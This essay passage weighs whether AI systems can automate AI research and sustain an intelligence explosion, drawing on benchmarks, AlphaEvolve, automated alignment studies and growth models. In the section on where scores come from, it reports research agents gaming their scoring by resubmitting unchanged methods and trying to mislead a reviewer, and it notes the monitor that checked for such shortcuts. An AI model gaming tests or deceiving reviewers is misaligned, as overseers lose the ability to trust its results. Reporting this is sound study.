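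Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long made the related argument that predicting text doesn't give a system a good enough model of the world to plan with. This objection matters most for spreading, because an AI can improve training code without knowing much about how physical objects behave. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. That would be a problem for sustaining, because AI systems doing research without people would keep running into such cases. Even if both objections are right, AI may still be able to speed up the work that people now give it.

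### Learned expectations and cheap experiments

A language model has read much of what people have published about training neural networks, so it has some idea of which changes tend to interact and what usually causes a loss spike. It can use these starting expectations, which statisticians call *priors*, to judge which of the 1,024 combinations are more promising. The model can also write and run its own experiments, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Good priors and many experiments might then do the job that a theory does for a human scientist.

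The history of the ARC puzzles gives this reply some support. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Later entrants trained a neural network further on each puzzle's own examples, which reached 53.5 per cent on the private test in 2024. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's model had scored 97.5 per cent on a similar hidden set and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

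Some of this may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few new ones are very unfamiliar to the model. The paper suggests that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. In the paper's tests, Gemini 3, a Google model, used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt didn't mention it.

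This is a flaw in a test of adaptation, but it's a good method for automating research if a developer can generate enough similar problems and check the answers. AI research provides many such problems, but they don't include a failure that appears once, at full scale, for reasons nobody has seen before.

Experiments also stop helping when the truth isn't among the explanations that a system can express. A coin-tossing example from MIRI's reply to Chollet makes this very clear. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to predict the next toss of a coin that may be biased. After *h* heads and *t* tails, it gives the probability of heads as

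(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *t* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. Given enough tosses, it learns any fixed bias. But suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After sixteen tosses there have been eight of each, so the rule gives 9/18, or a half. After a million tosses it still gives a half, though a person would see the pattern within a dozen. More data doesn't help, because the rule only counts heads and tails and can't represent their order.

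Yudkowsky used the example to show that some learners are more general than others. A language model can represent a very wide range of patterns, including this one, so it is a much better learner than Laplace's rule. We would need to test whether it can build an explanation from ideas that nobody has supplied.

### ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo, and can select a cell. The player has to try actions, see what happens, and work out from that what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are and how to win.

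Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing games. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that blind search couldn't get past any level after the first, even when experiments are quick and easy to run.

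About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. AI systems scored below 1 per cent at launch. The score depends on the number of actions as well as success, so a system that wins after a lot of trial and error gets less credit.

Scores rose very quickly over the next six months. They depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider's own features also let the model retain its hidden reasoning between turns, and they condense long conversations so that the model can continue.

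| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best at launch | below 1% | – |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores in the right-hand column aren't comparable with those in the middle. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Sol scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI says the settings tripled the score, which implies that it started from about 13 per cent rather than 7.8, so OpenAI's test evidently differed from the official one in other ways too.

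ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result without them. Much of its trouble in the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to automating research, because a company doing that would use whatever memory features it had.

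With OpenAI's features and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, so it didn't win by making a huge number of attempts either. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But only moves in the game count as actions, so Astra may have considered far more possibilities between moves than any person would.

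Astra's records look much like theory building. It invented a compact notation for a game's objects and rules. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. It began one maze-like game by writing a program to find its way around, then added rules for fighting guards, then a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. In this account, Astra mostly extends a theory that was correct but incomplete. Abandoning a theory that had worked well for several levels would be stronger evidence of general adaptive reasoning.

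Targeted training may explain some of the rise in scores. Anthropic hasn't said why Opus 5 improved so much on earlier models, and The Decoder considers such training a plausible cause. If developers trained their models on large numbers of similar games, high scores would be weaker evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

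### Discovering hidden laws

Some newer tests, such as NewtonBench, come closer to science by having an agent discover a law through experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench as having 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its designers altered familiar laws so that a model couldn't simply recall them. For example, gravity might weaken with distance at a different rate. The agent has to recover the altered equation from experiments it chooses. The designers can make this harder by using a more complicated equation or by embedding it in a larger system that involves other equations.

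The agent gets a good deal of help in NewtonBench. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the agent already knows which variables are relevant, so it has to find how they combine but never has to suspect that an important one is missing. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms that an agent can explore freely, but most rooms change only one physical law, so they involve little of the interaction between laws that makes research hard.

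*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of the harder problem. The agent first learns a theory that is exactly right for the cases it is given. It then enters a larger world where the theory fails, and it must find the replacement.

The hidden law is like a system of clerks serving 36 shop counters in several buildings. A short introduction introduces the agent to five counters that have one clerk each, so it learns that every counter has its own clerk, who works at a steady rate. In the rest of the world, one clerk may serve several counters in turn, even in different buildings. Some maintenance jobs move a counter from one clerk to another. At the end of every cycle, a scheduled reorganisation leaves only nine clerks for all 36 counters, so 27 counters are idle at any moment. The agent can see the counters but not the clerks, and it has to explain why everything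 keeps slowing to a stop.

The real version has five domains with their own instruments, and the problem in each has a plausible explanation that applies only to that domain. In one the problem looks like limited capacity, and in another it looks like a clash between signals. The agent can patch its theory separately in every domain and never notice that the same hidden cause is behind all five problems. It has 200 actions, each of which uses up resources, and gets no score or hints along the way. At the end it has to predict exactly three instrument readings after an intervention it hasn't seen before.

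Li and colleagues tested eleven models with a basic set-up. When the models had to find the replacement theory themselves, they rejected the old one in 46.1 per cent of episodes on average, but none ever proposed the hidden clerks or redescribed the counters in terms of those clerks.

They failed in different ways. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol ran ten interventions and corrected a mistake in its own notes, but then extended its explanation beyond what its evidence supported. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller Google model, ran no interventions and inferred a rule from the timing of the breakdown without ever testing it.

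The researchers also varied how much help the agents had. One aid was a document that described the hidden law in general terms, without the details needed for a prediction. Agents with this document tried 14.8 interventions per episode instead of 5.0, which is direct evidence that having a theory changes which experiments a system runs. But the document added only about one discovery out of a possible eighteen. The other aid, which collected related evidence from different places, added about half a discovery.

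More experiments mostly didn't make up for a missing theory. A scripted sequence needs only 39 actions to collect the readings for the final prediction, so 200 should be ample. When Li and colleagues let Sol take 2,000 actions on one version of the world, it had gathered its last new evidence before the final test by action 168, and then mostly waited. They also tried a search method that kept a population of candidate explanations, altered them, and retained those that best fitted past events. It added 0.18 discoveries on average, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Another method had the agent look for tests that could refute its ideas. The agent then intervened in far more episodes, but the number of discoveries barely changed.

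The strongest systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made 7.6 and 7.1 discoveries per episode when run in their developers' own coding tools, against 3.5 for the eleven other models on the same versions of the world. Without the document, Fable redescribed the counters in terms of the hidden clerks in five of eight episodes, but it never stated the rule that assigns counters to clerks. In one of those episodes, it got two of the three readings right and missed the third by one. No system got all three right within 200 actions, though Fable did once when given 600 actions and both aids.

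With its developer's memory features, Astra solves almost all of ARC-AGI-3, but it fails every time to make the final prediction in *ULTRADISCOVERY*. The games probably suit it better because a player knows when it has completed a level, the early levels teach ideas that the later ones need, and nobody gives the player a false theory at the start. AI research partly resembles both tests. Researchers can see a training run's loss at every step, much as a player can see when it has completed a level, but the cause of a loss spike may be a quantity that nobody has thought to measure.

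Li and colleagues haven't yet tested people in their world, so it isn't clear that a typical scientist would do better than the AI systems. Even if most scientists would fail, AI systems could still be missing something research depends on, because a field needs only a few people to find a hidden variable and everyone else can read about it.

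## The case from narrow superhuman performance

A system that would never find a hidden variable can still make a training run cheaper. People who think narrow superhuman performance is enough for an intelligence explosion start from work of this kind. Their argument, in outline:

1. Many tasks in AI research have a measurable score, such as how fast a program runs.
2. AI systems already beat skilled people at some of these tasks.
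3. Better results on them make the next model more capable, or cheaper to train.
4. The next model is then better at the same tasks.
5. So the feedback loop can start without AI that forms and revises theories as a good scientist does.

People disagree about how much of AI research the first premise covers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, assumes that much of the work is software engineering.

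The loop requires the fourth step. The optimizing compiler in Yudkowsky's example gains little from optimizing itself a second time, whereas a new language model may find improvements that the previous one missed.

### Search against an automatic scorer

Much of the evidence comes from systems that use one simple algorithm:

1. Propose a change to a program.
2. Run the changed program.
3. Score the result automatically.
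4. Keep the best versions so far.
5. Propose further changes to those, and repeat.

None of these steps requires a theory of why a change works. The proposals could be random, like mutations in natural selection, but then nearly all would make the program worse. If one in 10,000 random changes helps, compared with one in 20 of a language model's suggestions, finding an improvement by random changes takes 500 times as many runs on average.

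AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic example of reaching superhuman performance through a loop with an automatic score. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its neural network took a position as input, suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used this output to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero could beat a world-champion program in each game.

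AI research is harder to simulate and evaluate than chess. The rules of chess provide a perfect simulation that takes almost no compute, and checkmate is indisputable. AlphaZero's training loop also improved only its play. People at DeepMind had designed its learning method, and no amount of chess would have improved that method. In Chalmers's terms, AlphaZero became more skilled without becoming more able to create better systems.

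### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing costs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same algorithm to code and uses language models to propose the changes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, typically a naive one. The user usually also supplies the evaluator, a program that scores each attempt.

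*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs and prompts from its records and uses language models to write modifications. It then compiles and scores the new programs and adds the best of the correct ones to its collection.

A search like this can get stuck on variants of one idea, because a better idea may be discarded if its first version scores slightly worse. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves some variety, for instance by evolving several separate groups of programs, or by judging programs on length and complexity as well as score.

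Novikov and colleagues introduced AlphaEvolve and reported two results that made Google's computing more efficient. The first was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so a good rule avoids using up one resource long before the other. AlphaEvolve proposed rules, and a simulator scored them on past workloads. The winning rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The second was a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that piece of code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

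AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to write its proposals, so these models helped make their successors faster to train. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the effect is small. The 23 per cent gain in the code reduced total training time by only 1 per cent, because that code accounts for about a twentieth of the total. A 90-day training run would finish about 22 hours early, and halving the training time would take 69 successive 1 per cent savings.

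Other developers can use the method too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic's task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model shows how quickly models are improving at this sort of work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, gives the scores in *Automating AI Research* (2026):

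| Date | Model | Average speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. A researcher with a month might get much further, so 4× isn't the limit of human performance.

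Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. AlphaEvolve, for example, achieved a gain of 23 per cent on one component of Gemini's training code, which Google's engineers had good reason to tune long before AlphaEvolve worked on it. Comparing Claude models is more informative because they all had the same task. The average speed-up rose eighteenfold in eleven months.

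### Automated alignment researchers

Running speed is easy to score. AI systems have also done well in alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend, though a good measure of success is harder to design there.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

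Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and had AI agents look for ways to train each one out of a small open model. For each behaviour, the process was as follows:

1. Four agents survey the published research.
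2. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or imitating a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and all five agents can see the result.
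6. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop improving.

The score is the geometric mean, across the benchmarks, of the proportion of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a method achieves 60 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by specialising in one benchmark. The scoring program also rejects any method that significantly reduces the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

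The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how well the method works. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement was typically off by two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was.

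Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and another 30 without one. Surprisingly, the two groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a person to give them a starting idea. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, so none of them were working without human ideas.

The agents mostly refined existing methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one approach, which trains the model on better answers it has produced itself. They did switch to another type of training on two of the behaviours when it scored higher. But they got a new score after every half-hour of training, whereas scientists often have to decide whether a theory has failed without such regular feedback.

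In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet but hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised Opus's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can apparently do a substantial part of the work of finishing a stronger one, at least for behaviours that people have already identified and know how to test for.

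### Open mathematical problems

In mathematics, a correct proof settles the question, so a system has less room to score well without succeeding. Progress has been extremely fast. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an earlier interview that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as low- or mid-tier problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Clark describes a team that had a Gemini model try about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which the team considered interesting.

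By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was claiming to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the solution took 88 hours. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

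AlphaEvolve instead maintains a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). This works well when a mathematician wants an object, such as an arrangement of points, and can measure how good each candidate is.

Success in mathematics has been a poor sign of wider ability, though. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls that three years earlier he asked Sanderson, a mathematics educator, whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the medal would be just another benchmark, and he was right.

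### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thinks that AI research will follow mathematics. His argument is roughly this:

1. Wherever developers can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
2. AI research also has answers that developers can check.
3. AI companies care whether a method works, and don't need a deep theory of why.
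4. So AI will soon be as good as the best people at AI research.

The third step is partly a reply to Ord, who wrote that AI was starting to automate proof but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel says that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He agrees that they matter a great deal in mathematics, where the point is to extend human understanding and inventing group theory was worth more than settling any number of obscure conjectures. But a method that made training 10 per cent cheaper would be valuable to an AI company even if nobody understood it.

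Patel also thinks that the field's big ideas were smaller leaps than they seem. Many researchers had already identified attention as a good way to pass information across long sequences before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Current models are good at connecting ideas from different papers. But it's much easier to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together. A system in 2015 would have had to pick attention out of all the other promising ideas of the time.

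Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. He thinks AI usually advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. In his view, AI can't yet produce radically new ideas, but it could keep improving itself without them, though more slowly. Anthropic makes the same argument in *When AI builds itself*, but Clark co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

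Marin's unstable training run fits this description very well, but the team found the fix only after giving up its first theory and trying several other remedies. So even routine engineering can involve a lot of theory revision. If most failures are like this one, AI could need general adaptive reasoning to scale up existing methods, even if no new invention comparable to the transformer is needed.

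AI agents also trailed human researchers on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in Clark's essay in which agents train small models to do better on a set of tests. In April 2026, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, while the versions that human researchers had trained scored 51 per cent.

### Could narrow skills produce the missing abilities?

Current models learn little that lasts from experience after training, and they need far more practice than people do. In a bolder version of the argument, they could perhaps overcome these weaknesses if they were good enough at one narrow job, building *training environments* (practice tasks with automatic checks).

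Suppose an AI system starts work with an unfamiliar accounting program.

1. It notices that it often gets foreign invoices wrong.
2. It writes thousands of practice invoices, along with a program that checks whether the accounts balance.
3. It trains a copy of itself on them.
4. The copy handles foreign invoices correctly, carries on working, and notices the next difficulty.

The result looks much like learning on the job. It relies on problems often being easier to set and check than to solve, just as checking a sudoku is easier than completing one. A system could therefore keep setting itself problems slightly beyond its current ability. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes Patel's prediction that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today.

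But building training environments may not be a narrow skill. Accounts can balance even if every payment is under the wrong heading, so a copy of the AI trained only to make them balance could learn to misfile payments. Someone who understood accounting would notice this flaw in the environment. If the AI has to understand each new field well enough to notice such flaws, it needs much of the general ability that the environments were supposed to produce.

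This is less of a problem in programming, where exact checks are common. But each new skill would require another training run, which could be very expensive. The skills might also be spread across many specialised models, so that only the collection as a whole would be general.

AI could also find a better learning algorithm. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that people invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. In the same way, an AI that was only trying to raise a few scores might come across an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. It wouldn't have to understand why the algorithm worked. But the algorithm would have to score better than its rivals in small experiments, or the search would discard it.

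### Where the scores come from

Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, objected that anyone who wants to optimize a metric has to define it first. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them.

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system towards valid solutions. The search was automatic, but people had to do a lot of research before it could produce anything useful.

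Patel replies that AI researchers already have good measures. For the first stage of training, they can use the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. For more general abilities, he suggests measuring how fast a model masters a new video game, or how fast a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. The relativity test would be very hard to fake, but a poor guide for a search. Almost every proposal would score zero, so the scores wouldn't show which ones were closer to success.

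He has a better answer on training data, which people often regard as the part of AI development most dependent on human expertise. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and methods of generating artificial text, and AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

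Even when a score exists, optimising it can miss the real goal. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents optimised a single benchmark, the resulting methods didn't generalise, so the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. They also identified 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing.

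None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The danger is greater in a loop without people, because a model that had learned to exploit its tests might then design its successor's tests.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to develop open language models, expects AI to become central to AI development without causing an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, he argues that friction will use up more and more of the gains, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He sees three main sources of friction:

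- The research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many different improvements work together.
- Each additional agent helps less. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents at once, but few people could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar to one another, so they tend to have similar ideas.
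- Experiments require computing power, and people decide who gets it. Lambert doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to use without supervision.

He had made a related point a year earlier in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, far exceeded human ability in an environment consisting only of Go, whereas AI research isn't a closed system with simple checks. For example, he says his team added a small set of instruction-following examples to the Tülu 3 model's training data and found that the model also got better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that a search could not have reached through gradual improvement. But an automated system that tested every new model on mathematics might well have found it too.

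Some later evidence supports Lambert. Chen and colleagues' agents did have similar ideas, and nearly all of them used the same approach to sycophancy. But in 2025 Lambert also saw no sign that language models were on a path like AlphaGo's, and their results on training code and open mathematical problems now look much more like that path. Chen and colleagues' agents could also improve more than one number at a time, reducing all ten kinds of bad behaviour together in week-long runs on two larger models.

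An AI company cares about far more than ten scores. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

In a comment on the 2025 essay, a reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely argued that forecasts of very fast progress assume AI will eventually beat people at all of AI research, including messy work with data and discovering new approaches. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but it means giving up the claim that narrow skill is enough.

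### How far narrow skill can take the loop

Narrow skill is enough to start the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by searching for faster code, with people supplying the goal and the test. However, the loop can still slow to a stop. The writer Ramez Naam argues that each increase in AI capability will produce a smaller speed-up.

Sustaining the loop is harder because people would no longer be there to supply new tests. If they left behind a hundred excellent ones, AI systems could improve until they scored nearly perfectly or learned to exploit the tests' flaws. They would then have to work out what the tests had failed to measure and design better ones. They might learn to do this by practising, as they have learned to write code and prove theorems. But Chen and colleagues' agents haven't demonstrated it, since people chose all ten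 behaviours and their benchmarks.

The case is weakest on whether superhuman performance in narrow domains would spread to other tasks. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editing. He expects faster AI research to produce models that can do both, but that depends on the research leading to more general ways to learn.

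## What happens when some research tasks stay with humans

Suppose AI systems write all the code for a new model and run all the experiments, but people still have to work out why a training run has failed. The project can't finish before the people do, however fast the AI becomes. How much this delays the project depends on how much of the work stays with people and whether the company can find ways around that work.

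### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to calculate the cost comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* the number of times faster it does that part. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a research project would take people 100 working days, and an AI works 100 times as fast as they do. If the AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work, it finishes that part in 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast as without the AI. If the AI takes over 99 days' worth, the project takes 1.99 days, which is 50 times as fast.

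Making the AI even faster would barely help in the 90-day case. An AI that worked 1,000 times as fast as people would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9, and an infinitely fast one would raise it to 10. But if the original AI learned to do half of what people still do, the speed-up would rise to 16.8. A missing ability therefore limits the speed-up more as the AI's other abilities improve.

The formula accounts for how much time a task takes but not for how important it is. Suppose high-level planning, which Owen's interviewees considered crucial, takes 2 per cent of a team's time and AI does everything else almost instantly. Research can then go 50 times as fast. But the team would spend all its time planning and would have to make 50 times as many decisions a year, with results coming in 50 times as fast. Its decisions would probably not be as good.

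Amdahl's law can underestimate the overall speedup, because companies can replace or reorganise tasks. Suppose experts used to spend a week choosing which of twenty designs to test. If tests become cheap enough, the company can test all twenty and skip that week. It might also have its experts write down how they judge a dataset, so that AI can apply their criteria to thousands of others.

The law can also overestimate the speed-up, because automation creates new bottlenecks, such as checking the AI's work. If checking takes people five days, the project takes 15.9 days and the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 6.3. Inputs that were never scarce may also become scarce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that training data could be one of them.

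It's hard to infer from the pace of progress how much of the work AI does. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic's computing power has also been growing, which could explain part of the speedup.

### Full automation and the threshold

If AI can do all of the research, *f* is 1 and the speed-up is *s*. Progress then accelerates if AI gets better at research faster than improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this case with computing power held fixed, so all the gains have to come from software, which includes network designs, training methods and data.

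The report uses a toy model in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. The discoveries in two papers halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

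Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. In general, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

The *returns to software research*, or *r*, express this as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The threshold follows in four steps:

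1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who supply effort twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before.

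At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
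| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even at *r* = 0.8, where progress slows from the start, software becomes 32 times as efficient in just over seven months. People at the time could easily mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### What the data can say about r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought cites a finding that algorithms of many kinds improved by about 28 per cent a year, while the number of people trained or employed in computing grew by about 7 per cent. That gives an *r* of about 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

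Epoch AI's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as entirely new abilities, so Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past software gains came while computing power was growing. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 0.7 times as long.

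Better statistics on the same history might not narrow this range much, because it isn't clear whose effort to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year. If software efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, *r* is 1.1 using OpenAI's staff and 4.4 using the sector's. OpenAI's staff are too narrow a measure because language models use many ideas from elsewhere, including a method of connecting layers that came from image recognition, but the whole sector is too broad because much of its research has nothing to do with language models.

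Estimates of efficiency growth are no more reliable. Those that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. There is also no precedent for an intelligence explosion, in which the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold within a few years. Many of those researchers would probably try the same things, and some discoveries can't be made until others have been.

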